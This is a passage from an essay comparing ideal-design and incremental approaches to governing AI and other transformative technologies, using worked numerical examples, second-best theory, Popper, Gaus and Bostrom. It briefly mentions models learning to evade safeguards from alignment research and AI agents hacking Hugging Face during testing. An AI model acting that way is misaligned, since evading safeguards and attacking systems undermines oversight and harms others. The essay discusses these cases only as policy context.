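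Suppose the agreement starts with none of the features, and its members make one change at a time, accepting only changes that improve it. Adding either inspection or sanctions would reduce its value from 4 to 3, so they add reporting, which raises it to 5. Any one further change would reduce the value to 4, so they stop. They have reached a local peak, where every small change would make the agreement worse even though a quite different agreement would be better. The best agreement, with inspection and sanctions but no reporting, is worth 9.

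Sen is right that the members can tell that 5 is better than 4 without knowing about the 9. But Simmons is also right that this improvement took them further from the best agreement, which was two changes away and is now three.

Members who start with reporting do worse overall than those who start with inspection, even if they eventually reach the same arrangement. Suppose each change takes effect at the start of a year. Members who add inspection first and sanctions second get 3, 9, 9 and 9 over four years, a total of 30. Members who begin with reporting can add inspection, then add sanctions, and then drop reporting. They get 5, 4, 7 and 9, a total of 25. Those who stop at reporting get 5 every year, a total of 20. They may well stop there, since anyone who proposes inspection has to persuade the others to accept a worse year first.

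The starting point matters too. If members always choose the single change that improves the agreement most, six of the eight possible starting agreements lead to one with inspection and sanctions. Members get stuck only if they start with no features or with reporting alone.

Members can escape the local peak without an ideal. Those who started with no features could have considered changing two at once, since there are only three pairs to check and one of them is worth 9. This gets harder as agreements grow. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible agreements, and the best one may require changing five or six features together. Simmons's argument is therefore strongest when features interact in large groups, which is also when the ideal is hardest to find.

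### The theorem of the second best

A reformer who knows the ideal but cannot fully achieve it can make a mistake by achieving as much of it as possible, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Economists had listed the conditions under which a market is efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others is not generally best. The best arrangement still available, called the second best, may differ from the ideal in every other respect too.

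Suppose a factory is the only seller of a chemical. Buyers would pay 20 for the first tonne, 18 for the second and 2 less for each further tonne. Each tonne costs 5 to make, and the smoke from making it does 6 in damage to the neighbours, which the factory does not pay for. Society gains from a tonne only if someone values it at more than 11, so the best output is 5 tonnes, with a total gain of 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25. Competition between sellers and a tax of 6 per tonne to cover the damage would together produce this result.

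Now suppose the government cannot impose the tax. If the factory has to charge every buyer the same price, it earns most by selling 4 tonnes at 14 a tonne, and society gains 24. If the government brings in competitors, the price falls and output rises to 8 tonnes. The last three tonnes do more harm than good, so society's gain drops to 16. Competition is part of the ideal, but without the tax it makes things worse, because the monopoly was keeping the pollution down.

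The same thing can happen in the agreement. Suppose sanctions are impossible because a powerful member would veto them. The four remaining agreements are worth 4 with no features, 3 with inspection alone, 5 with reporting alone and 4 with both. Inspection alone matches the ideal in including inspection and leaving out reporting, but it is the worst of the four. Reporting alone is the best, although it differs from the ideal in all three features.

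This counts against judging a reform by how much it resembles an ideal. It should also concern marginal reformers. The government that broke up the monopoly repaired a real fault, but the result was worse because another fault remained. In discussing piecemeal policy, Lipsey and Lancaster themselves concluded that rules that would be right if applied throughout an economy may do harm when applied to only part of it.

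The theorem does not show that moving closer to an ideal is usually harmful. Closeness to the ideal is a safe guide to improvement when features work independently, and it may be a fair one when they interact only weakly. A reformer needs causal knowledge to find out which case applies.

### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus made interactions of this kind central to *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He described possible societies as points on a landscape, where societies with similar institutions lie close together and the height of each point represents how just that society would be by some chosen standard. Replying to essays about the book, Gaus (2018) wrote that its main theme was that social philosophy studies complex systems, whose parts affect one another.

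The shape of the landscape determines whether an ideal is useful. If institutions do not interact, the landscape has one smooth peak, so every improvement leads towards the top and nobody needs to know where the top is. In the agreement, for example, adding either inspection or sanctions alone reduces the value by 1. If the two did not interact, adding both would bring the agreement's value to 2 instead of 9.

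At the other extreme, every institution affects every other so strongly that similar societies have unrelated levels of justice. An ideal cannot usefully guide reform there either, because the societies most similar to the best one may be terrible. For Gaus, an ideal can guide reform only if the landscape lies somewhere between these extremes, with several peaks but also some tendency for similar societies to be similarly just.

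On a landscape of that kind, people know most about societies like their own, which Gaus calls the neighbourhood. They can correct mistakes about existing institutions by observing them, but they cannot observe a society that has never existed to check their beliefs about it. In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett (2020) explains that, on Gaus's account, errors also build up. A mistake about one institution leads to mistakes about the institutions that interact with it, and those mistakes spread further as the imagined society becomes less familiar.

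Small chances of error can add up quickly. A design that changes ten features contains 45 pairs of features that might interact. If an expert has a 99 percent chance of being right about each pair (an invented figure), and the mistakes are independent, the chance of being right about all 45 is about 64 percent. If the chance for each pair is 90 percent, the chance of being right about all 45 is below 1 percent. Not every mistake would ruin the design, but an expert would be unwise to claim much confidence in it.

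People may therefore have to make what Gaus calls the Choice, between an improvement in their neighbourhood, which they understand fairly well, and a move towards a distant ideal, which might be far better but which they know little about. The "tyranny" in his title is the danger that people devoted to an ideal will accept a less just society for the sake of a perfect one they have misjudged. He suggests that a society should let people with different ideals explore different parts of the landscape and learn from one another.

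In the model, becoming more similar to another arrangement counts as progress towards it. As Barrett points out, this is not always true, and the exceptions matter for treaties. Adding inspection to the agreement appears to bring it halfway to inspection and sanctions. But inspectors who uncovered embarrassing secrets might provoke such a backlash that members refused sanctions for a generation. Voluntary reporting takes the agreement further from the ideal on paper, yet it might build enough trust for members to accept inspectors later. Knowing how similar the arrangements are isn't enough to tell which of these would happen.

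### Starting from failures

In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory* (2012), David Wiens argues that reformers should start by studying what has gone wrong. He compares institutions to buildings. An architect decides what values a house should express, and an engineer makes sure the roof stays up. Wiens thinks philosophers who start from ideal principles have concentrated on the architecture and neglected the engineering.

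His main example comes from international law. In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed that governments should recognise a new state only if it protected basic human rights at home, respected the rights of people in other countries, was at least minimally democratic, and had not been formed by overthrowing a legitimate state. Governments that abused human rights could then no longer use the privileges of sovereignty to shield themselves.

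Wiens objects that states make international law, and many would have no reason to adopt Buchanan's conditions for recognition. Governments that abuse rights would draw attention to their own conduct by adopting them. Governments with better records often trade with abusive ones, and Wiens put the share of the world's oil produced by Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and China at about 36 percent. The conditions may describe a just practice of recognition, but Wiens thinks Buchanan pays too little attention to whether states would adopt and enforce them.

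In his alternative, failure analysis, reformers identify a failure, diagnose its causes and design something that would avoid it. They then look for ways the new design might fail, including by closing off better options later, and revise it if necessary. A proposal is a hypothesis about what will work, and new evidence may overturn it.

Wiens argues that people can find institutional failures by comparing the present situation with feasible alternatives. He defines a failure as an injustice that people could remedy. He is answering the objection that nobody can recognise a failure without knowing what success would look like, and that people disagree about the purpose of political institutions, unlike the purpose of a bridge. In his health care example, some people would rank countries by how healthy their citizens are and others by who has access to treatment. Both groups could still agree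 that wider access would improve health care in the United States, and that better health outcomes would improve it in Nigeria. They need moral values to make these judgements, but they do not need to know what an ideal health system would look like.

He also warns that a blueprint can hide failures. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he argues that believers in unregulated markets came to equate liberty with the market, and so failed to notice when markets restricted it.

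In the agreement example, failure analysis could do better than a search through single changes. Suppose the agreement has no features yet, and its members ask why states cheat and find that nobody sees or punishes the cheating. They would have good reason to propose inspection and sanctions together, which would take them straight from 4 to 9. They would not need to value all eight agreements or know that they had found the best one. But if they noticed only that nobody sees the cheating, they might add inspection alone and fall to 3.

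Much also depends on what counts as "feasible", which Wiens leaves for others to define. Members with voluntary reporting have nothing to remedy if the word covers only agreements that are one change away, but they have a large failure to remedy if it covers agreements three changes away. A reformer with a broad view of what is feasible will consider some of the same arrangements as someone who designs ideal institutions, although for different reasons.

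Wiens thinks ideals can prompt reform but should not guide its design. Comparing the world with a perfect one can make people dissatisfied with conditions they had taken for granted and prompt them to look for causes and remedies.

### Reform in a complex society

Barrett agrees with Simmons that solving problems one at a time is too short-sighted, but thinks ideals are a poor remedy. Barrett distinguishes two kinds of complexity. One is combinatorial complexity, which means that reforms that are good separately may be bad together. For example, a country might benefit from either more generous welfare programmes or more open borders, but doing both might strain the programmes until they broke down.

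Transitional complexity means that one change affects which changes can follow. Even if the two reforms would work well together, opening the borders first might reduce public support for welfare. A reform can also create groups with an interest in keeping it, which leads to lock-in. Or it can provoke a campaign to reverse it, as Prohibition did in the United States.

Both kinds of complexity are reasons to look beyond the next problem, but they also make an ideal that takes everything into account very hard to use. According to Barrett, anyone who aims at an ideal has to judge which arrangements are feasible, which of those is the most just, and which present changes would lead there. A reformer who was 70 percent sure of each judgement, with independent errors, would have only a 34 percent chance of being right about all three. New technologies and unexpected crises would probably reduce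 that chance further over several decades.

He proposes that reformers try to make institutions "progressive", by which he means better at getting better. Progressive institutions try many promising solutions, keep those that succeed, drop those that fail and help people learn from both. The idea has much in common with Karl Popper's case for social experiment. Like the vector field of Bostrom and colleagues, it gives reformers a direction without specifying an ideal to reach.

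For the agreement, this might mean letting groups of members test different combinations of features and publish the results. If one group tried inspection with sanctions, the others would learn of the 9 without having to predict it. Members could also let each feature expire after a few years unless they voted to keep it, so that a disappointing one did not become permanent.

Experiments of this kind are harder with treaties than with towns or schools, because there may be only one agreement on a given subject, and states that join a weaker version may draw business away from the others. Members who can easily improve a flexible agreement can also usually dismantle it just as easily. Barrett acknowledges that knowledge and flexibility can both serve bad ends, so reformers have to consider how a society selects changes as well as how quickly it makes them.

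### Acting on an uncertain ideal

Reformers can be unsure what the best arrangement would deliver, whether they could reach it, and what "best" means. These doubts affect the arguments differently.

Suppose the members of the agreement suspect that inspection and sanctions work well together. They assign a probability of *q* to the combination being worth 9 a year. Otherwise the two features do not interact, and the combination is worth 2 a year. The members can add inspection in the first year, which is worth 3, and sanctions in the second, and will then keep both. Over five years they expect 3 + 4 × (9*q* + 2(1 − *q*)), which equals 11 + 28*q*. Reporting would give them 5 a year, or 25 in total, so they should pursue the ideal if *q* is greater than one half.

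How high *q* must be depends on how far ahead the reformers look. It would have to exceed 71 percent over two years, but only 44 percent over twenty. Simmons's warning therefore matters most for patient reformers with fairly good evidence, and Gaus's for those with poor evidence or little time. Two people could accept both warnings and disagree only about the value of *q*.

Doubt about reaching the ideal raises the problem of the second best. Suppose the members are confident that inspection and sanctions together would have a value of 9, but not that a powerful state will allow sanctions. If they add inspection first and sanctions never follow, they are left with 3. Let *s* be the chance that sanctions follow. Leaving aside the time each change takes, inspection is the better first step if 9*s* + 3(1 − *s*) is greater than 5, the value of choosing reporting. This is true when *s* is greater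 than one third. Below that, they should choose reporting, even though they know what the ideal is.

Disagreement about values strengthens Sen's argument, since comparing available options may be all that people can do together. But a partly shared ideal can also be enough. If half the members think the best agreement has inspection and sanctions, and the other half would add reporting, they can work together on inspection and sanctions and argue about reporting later. Defenders of ideal theory often make this point, adding that an ideal can be incomplete and open to revision. Barrett replies that the missing parts may matter, because a feature that looks desirable in isolation may not belong in the best complete arrangement. In this case the disagreement over reporting is harmless, since inspection and sanctions are worth at least 7 with or without it.

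Reformers who expect to revise their ideal have less reason to accept losses now for its sake. They may find in twenty years that they made those sacrifices to move in the wrong direction, and that reversing course is slow or impossible. Transformative technologies make this more likely, because the best way to govern them may change as they develop.

It can be sensible to aim at something we know is not ideal. Barrett gives the example of a pandemic in which one of several new drugs would stop the disease, but nobody knows which, and the others may be dangerous. The ideal would be to give everyone the right drug immediately, but doctors should run trials first, even though the delay rules out that ideal.

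Barrett would give closeness to a present ideal only a little weight, mainly when other considerations are nearly balanced. If the members of the agreement trusted the table, this would be too cautious, since inspection and sanctions are worth almost twice as much as reporting. It would be reasonable if the 9 were only a guess about an agreement nobody had tried.

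## The case for small and reversible steps

Most designs for governing transformative technologies describe institutions that nobody has tried, so any estimate of their value is largely a guess. Many people conclude that reformers should take small steps that are easy to reverse. They argue that people cannot foresee the effects of a large redesign, that its errors are hard to undo, and that small steps teach reformers things they could not have worked out in advance.

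The argument is about the size of steps, so it does not automatically favour the marginal approach. It is strongest against designers who want to build a whole ideal at once.

### Foreseeing the effects of a redesign

Large groups of people often produce results that none of them intended. Barrett gives the example of housing, where the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people who only want to avoid being a small racial minority in their neighbourhood can end up in starkly segregated ones. When one family leaves, the balance changes for its neighbours, and some of them leave too. So a planner could know what every resident wanted and still fail to predict the result.

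The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought officials should plan around this kind of ignorance. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he contrasted two ways of making policy. Officials who use the "root" method settle their values, list every policy that might serve them and work out the consequences of each. Those who use the "branch" method, or muddle through, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and ignore the rest. They also work out their values and goals as they analyse these policies, and the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* calls the two tasks "closely intertwined". A regulator may not know how much safety is worth giving up for innovation in general, but may be able to say whether a slightly lower risk of accidents justifies three more months of testing.

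Lindblom judged a policy by whether people could agree on it, even if they had different reasons. In the United States, liberals supported an extension of old-age insurance because it strengthened federal welfare, while conservatives hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Governments could also agree on a channel for reporting AI accidents for different reasons. One might want to protect its networks, and another to be seen as a responsible power.

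Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and finds that the criticism has held up well. But someone could accept the criticism and still reject small steps, because planners who can compare only a few options need not pick the ones closest to the present. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Transformative technologies tend to change both the problems and the means.

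The effects of leaving institutions alone are also hard to predict. Nobody can say with much confidence what would happen if the bodies of 2026 were still governing AI in 2036, because the technology will be different by then. Keeping an institution the same may therefore be as large a gamble as redesigning it.

### Undoing mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against large redesigns in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time and concentrates on the most urgent evils. A piecemeal engineer might introduce health insurance. If the scheme went badly, the damage would be limited and a later government could change it.

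Popper thought utopian engineers would find their mistakes much harder to correct, because they would need so much power. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes his view that a blueprint for a whole society demands "a strong centralized rule of a few". Rebuilding a society takes many years and disrupts many lives, so the rulers receive many complaints and learn to ignore them. Some of those complaints are evidence that the plan is failing, but the rulers, who alone have the power to change it, are the people least likely to notice.

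In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argued that reason can help people choose the means to an end but cannot prove which ideal society is best, so utopians with rival ideals have to win one another over or crush one another. He advised reformers to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, since people agree about those more readily than about what an ideal society would look like.

Popper's warning applies more to some forms of global governance than to others. A world agency with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI would concentrate power much as he feared, and its staff might come to dismiss outside complaints. An ordinary treaty is less dangerous because its members keep their own governments and can usually leave, although they may also find it easy to defy a treaty they can easily leave. Popper did not object to every large reform. He thought piecemeal engineers could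 attempt constitutional reform as long as they expected surprises and were ready to deal with them. A review of the UN Charter could meet that condition if delegates made the new rules easier to amend than the old ones.

### Learning from small steps

Popper expected reformers to learn much as scientists do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his hope that the people and institutions of an open society would share the critical spirit of natural science. Small steps help because they make causes easier to identify. If a treaty introduced inspections, sanctions and the tracking of AI chips in the same year, and accidents then fell, nobody would know which measure to keep. Introducing the measures one by one would give its members a better chance of finding out.

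In *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) argue that experiments can teach people which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them. A country that tried publishing reports of every AI accident, for instance, might find that its citizens cared either more or less about openness than it had expected.

Barrett and Buchanan also identify four reasons why experiments may disappoint. One, the information problem, is that an experiment may not reveal anything useful. Social programmes that do well in small trials often do worse when governments extend them. Similarly, a trial of inspections at three cooperative AI companies would provide little evidence about how inspections would work at a company with something to hide.

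The selection bias problem is that people may never try the experiments that would teach them most. Few governments would volunteer to have their secret military laboratories inspected, although those laboratories may pose some of the greatest risks. The uptake problem is that people may not use the results well. Even if the UN's scientific panel reported that an inspection method works very well, no government would have to adopt it.

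Finally, some experiments carry unacceptable risks. A country could test looser rules for work on engineered pathogens and tighten them again after an accident, but it could not recall a pathogen that had begun to spread. A reformer therefore has to consider whether the possible harm can be reversed, as well as whether the rule can.

Barrett and Buchanan argue that injustice can make all four problems worse, and that under severe injustice experiments may even set progress back. For example, rich countries might run the riskiest trials in poor ones and keep most of the benefits. Barrett and Buchanan conclude that people should expect less of experiments and work to remedy the injustices that make them unreliable. Some of those remedies could be large reforms, which would then have to come before the small steps.

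### Safety without a master plan

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann considered how the world could live with nuclear weapons and other powerful inventions. He had worked on the atomic bomb and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had coped with tensions from new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Because faster machines did not make people react faster, societies took on larger tasks rather than finishing the same ones sooner. By 1955 some technologies affected the whole Earth, and societies had no room left to expand.

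Von Neumann doubted that a ban on dangerous technologies would work. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that any line between them would blur within about ten years, and a state that crossed it could gain a military advantage. Only a world authority could enforce the ban, but he argued that states able to create such a strong authority would already have resolved the conflicts that made it necessary.

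This is a serious difficulty for designs that assume a powerful world body from the start, but less of a problem for weaker arrangements. States that distrust each other can still agree on limited inspections, and a partial ban can at least slow the spread of a weapon.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion after the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. He concluded that the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He did not expect existing institutions to be enough, however, and called for new political forms and procedures, while warning that most early guesses about how technology will affect politics are wrong. One of his concerns was deliberate control of the world's climate, which no state has achieved and which he thought might make the problems of 1955 seem simple.

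Governments would find it hard to make every decision correctly. If each of twenty decisions has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 36 percent. A long sequence of small decisions is safe only if people notice the wrong ones and can correct them in time.

Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applies von Neumann's phrase to AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026). He expects AI policy to be a messy process of repeated correction, partly because experts change their minds about what is safe. Two or three years earlier, people working on AI safety generally wanted developers to train models on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They hoped the models would understand those intentions better. Many now take the opposite view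 because the same research can teach models how to evade safeguards. A binding international rule based on the earlier advice could have required developers to do something that experts now discourage.

He therefore favours institutions that would be useful in many possible futures and that keep options open, an idea close to what others call "radical optionality". One example is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he estimates would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of the national AI plan. Another is his proposal for an independent body to investigate AI accidents, modelled on the one that investigates American plane crashes. If either body proved useless, a government could close it and lose little besides the money spent.

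Watney thinks institutions should be ready to take radical measures if the evidence justifies them, rather than being "staid and incrementalist". The small steps he recommends are partly preparation for such measures.

### When a trial is worth the delay

After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, governments had to decide whether to reform their economies gradually or all at once in a "big bang". They had no established theory to guide them. Grigoriadis notes in lecture slides that the result could have resembled West Germany's economic miracle, the Weimar Republic or the break-up of Yugoslavia.

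In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, the economists Dewatripont and Roland (1995) model a government deciding how fast to reform, and in what order, when nobody knows how well the reforms will work overall or who will gain. They find that gradual reform may be easier to start, and that early reforms should create groups with an interest in later ones. Businesses may also invest more under gradual reform, because they gain less by waiting to see what happens. In a discussion-paper version, they add that this investment may make the reforms harder to reverse.

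A simple example shows when a pilot is worthwhile. Suppose a redesign of an international agency is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Reformers can introduce it in full immediately, or first run a pilot that reveals whether it works. The delay from the pilot subtracts 1 whatever the result, and undoing the redesign if it turns out to be bad subtracts another 1.

| | Redesign is good | Redesign is bad | Average |
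|---|---|---|---|
| **Full reform, undoing costs 2** | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| **Full reform, undoing costs more than 10** | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Pilot first** | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |

If undoing the full reform loses only 2, reformers should go ahead without a pilot, because advance warning of a bad result would save them little. If undoing it loses more than 10, they would do better to live with the bad result. The average then falls to 0, and the pilot is much better.

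Let *R* be the loss from undoing the full reform, up to a maximum of 10. Full reform is worth 5 − *R*/2 on average, which is less than 3.5 when *R* is greater than 3. Let *D* be the loss from delay. The pilot is worth 4.5 − *D*, so it has no advantage once *D* reaches 4.5, even if the full reform is impossible to undo. The pilot is better only when full reform is hard to reverse and delay does little harm.

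If the full reform cannot be undone, the pilot is better whenever the chance of a bad redesign exceeds one in nine. Reformers who are 95 percent sure of their design should therefore skip the pilot, but few designers of global institutions have good grounds for that much confidence.

The example also helps explain why gradual reform can be easier to start. Suppose the bad result were −14 instead of −10. An irreversible full reform would then be worth −2 on average, and governments would reject it. The pilot would still be worth 3.5, because governments would discover the problem before suffering the full loss.

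The calculation so far assumes that the pilot always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it is right with probability *a*, that reformers act on its result, and that the full reform cannot be undone. The pilot's value is then 10*a* − 6.5. A pilot that is right 80 percent of the time has a value of 1.5, but one that is right less than 65 percent of the time is worse than doing nothing. Barrett and Buchanan's information problem can therefore eliminate the whole benefit of starting with a pilot.

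Pilots are especially likely to mislead when reforms depend on one another. For instance, inspections may look useless in a trial without sanctions, so cautious reformers can end up rejecting them even if the two together would improve on the current system. Grigoriadis's slides cite this dependence as an argument for "big bang" reform, which makes all the changes at once. A pilot avoids the problem only if it includes all the parts that depend on each other, which may make it nearly as large as the full reform.

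Reversibility also has a political drawback, since opponents can use it too. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* points out that fast and gradual reformers both want their changes to last. Fast reformers try to make it hard for the next government to turn back, while gradual reformers try to win new supporters at each stage. In the example, a good redesign is worth 9 after a pilot only if its supporters are still in power when the pilot ends.

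Some proposals are harder to reverse than others. Governments can close a channel for reporting AI accidents almost as easily as they open it, so they have little reason to test it for long. But if an amendment to the UN Charter gave a permanent member of the Security Council a new power, that power would be as hard to remove as the veto. Reformers would be wise to test a change of that kind first, perhaps through a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly.

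### When technology moves faster than trials

AI may change too quickly for this method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year and about sevenfold in the ten months between the first two sessions of the UN's Global Dialogue.

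Fast progress makes a pilot less valuable in two ways. Delay does more harm, because people go without protection while the risks grow. The results also become less reliable, because an inspection method that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's. If the harm from delay in the example rose from 1 to 3, and the chance of a correct verdict fell from 100 to 80 percent, the pilot's net value would fall from 3.5 to -0.5.

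*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, discusses an older version of this problem, Collingridge's dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Reformers who wait for better evidence may be unable to act on it.

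In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that people have done surprisingly well at solving the problems that technology creates, as von Neumann hoped. But he doubts this will continue if AI far more capable than people makes new problems arise faster. He also worries about "recipes for ruin", instructions cheap and simple enough to follow that a small group could use them to cause a catastrophe. People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, so trial and error would not protect them from a recipe that worked the first time.

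Other researchers expect society to change more slowly than the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, may need years to reorganise its work around a model that took months to build. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

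Both claims can be true, because METR measures what models can do and Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with what happens when people use them. Which matters more depends on the harm. Changes in employment should come gradually if employers are slow to reorganise, which leaves time to try different policies. Accidents and deliberate attacks can happen much sooner. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so the damage did not depend on hospitals or employers adopting them.

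Large redesigns are also slow. The example assumes that reformers can introduce the full reform immediately, but major treaties usually take years. Watney notes that governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. If the choice is between a one-year pilot and a ten-year negotiation, fast technological progress is a reason to choose the pilot.

Reformers could also make trials faster. Watney suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them pursue it in different ways, so that a few years of work might teach as much as a decade would otherwise. Governments could also negotiate the full reform while a pilot was running, which would reduce the delay if the pilot succeeded. They would waste some effort if it failed, but that may be a reasonable risk when the technology is developing quickly.

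### Charges against ideal governance

Critics often call research on ideal AI governance dangerous, an objection that stems from Popper's warning about blueprints. They also say that such research discourages people and doesn't help them decide what to do.

Critics consider ideal designs dangerous partly because one way of life may not suit everyone. The American philosopher Robert Nozick listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Defenders of ideal governance reply that a design for public institutions need not tell anyone how to live, and that an ideal can give people more freedom to choose. When Karnofsky asked people which of several imagined utopias they would most like to live in, one that gave everyone wide freedom did much better than the less liberal ones.

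Critics also worry, as Gaus did, that people devoted to an ideal will excuse suffering in pursuit of it. Defenders answer that people can revise an ideal. They also compare ideals to thought experiments, which can expose the consequences of a principle before anyone acts on it. These are good arguments for research, but they are a weaker answer to Popper, who worried about rulers who had already staked their power on a plan. Such rulers might be unwilling to revise it.

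An ideal could also discourage people by showing how far they are from reaching it. Some advocates think warnings about human extinction are more effective than hopeful visions, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. Defenders of ideals reply that different people respond to different messages, and that hopeful visions have inspired many founders of technology companies. They also cite Al Gore's speech about a global information network that would spread prosperity, democracy and better health care. But a few successful visions are weak evidence, because people tend to forget the ones that inspired nobody.

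Critics call ideal designs useless because the future of AI is so uncertain that a detailed plan will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Defenders say that even a broad ideal can affect present choices. People who want machines to take over only dull tasks have reason to develop AI that works alongside employees, while those who hope machines will do all the work have more reason to prepare a universal basic income. A goal that people can reach by several routes also depends less on any one forecast. And planning can show people what they value, even if they never carry out the plan. Someone who finds that a world without work appeals to them mainly for the leisure could look for ways to share leisure more fairly now.

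Defenders have less to say about weirdness, though they concede that strange proposals may put people off. A reader of their replies objected that the problem is worse than defenders admit, because almost any detailed account of a world with advanced AI will seem strange. A secular democracy whose citizens send each other electronic messages would have baffled an educated person from a medieval monarchy, and advanced AI could change society at least as much. People who work on AI safety already struggle to be taken seriously, so strange designs might also discredit their more modest proposals.

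Designers could reduce this risk by discussing the strangest ideas among specialists and asking governments only for a sensible first step. But Dafoe hoped a shared vision would help rivals cooperate, which it cannot do if most of them have never heard of it.

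## Weak institutions as a reason for either approach

Supporters of both approaches usually agree that the institutions governing transformative technologies are too weak. Some conclude that the world should design stronger ones, while others think that governments unable to make a modest treaty work have little chance of building anything more ambitious. To choose between these conclusions, a reformer has to know what an institution lacks, why it lacks it, and whether supplying a little more of it would help.

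### Five kinds of weakness

A weak institution lacks the knowledge, capacity, authority, compliance or legitimacy that its task requires. Many institutions lack several of these, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one weakness may do nothing for another.

An institution lacks knowledge when it cannot tell what is dangerous. Some companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do roughly 80 percent of this work, voluntarily compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens. Nielsen notes that this screening looks for sequences similar to known threats, so it could miss a new one. He compares the problem to a nineteenth-century military leader's visit to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The visitor would see people processing uranium on an enormous scale and not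 know why.

Capacity means staff, money and equipment. A body with too little of it may know which laboratories to inspect but have no inspectors to send. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose staff are borrowed, has little capacity.

At least four international organisations write technical standards for AI, and none has the authority to make decisions that the others must accept. As Roberts, Hine and colleagues point out in *Global AI governance* (2024), a company can therefore "forum shop", choosing the body whose standard suits it best.

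Compliance is weak when states accept a rule but do little to follow it. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues reported that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed. The others faced no penalty, because the recommendation is not binding. Vague rules can hide weak compliance. Every member of the G20 group of large economies supports fairness in AI. In Europe this has meant restricting facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

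An institution lacks legitimacy when the people or states it affects do not accept its right to decide. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, published a draft of a binding AI convention in December 2023. Roberts and colleagues warned that states left out of drafting its earlier conventions had sometimes refused to ratify them and asked for a UN process instead. The OECD has a similar problem because some governments see it as a mainly European club.

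One of these weaknesses can also hide another. More inspectors will not help a body whose reports nobody acts on, and states may comply poorly because they never regarded the rules as legitimate.

### The argument for designing something stronger

Some people argue in four steps that the weakness of existing institutions is a reason to design ideal ones. First, transformative technologies will require far more governing capacity (the overall ability of institutions to do their job) than exists today. Second, improving existing institutions cannot close the gap in time. Third, an institution designed for the task could close it. Fourth, research on designs would make such an institution more likely to appear.

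The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the claim about demand in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Physicists did not know that the materials for a nuclear bomb are difficult to make until they investigated. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it. Nor could governments have removed all the glass and metal from the world. A few malicious people could have destroyed many cities.

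A civilisation might be in this position without suspecting it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, in which ordinary fires do not burn. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path.

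Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

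- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, especially where national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

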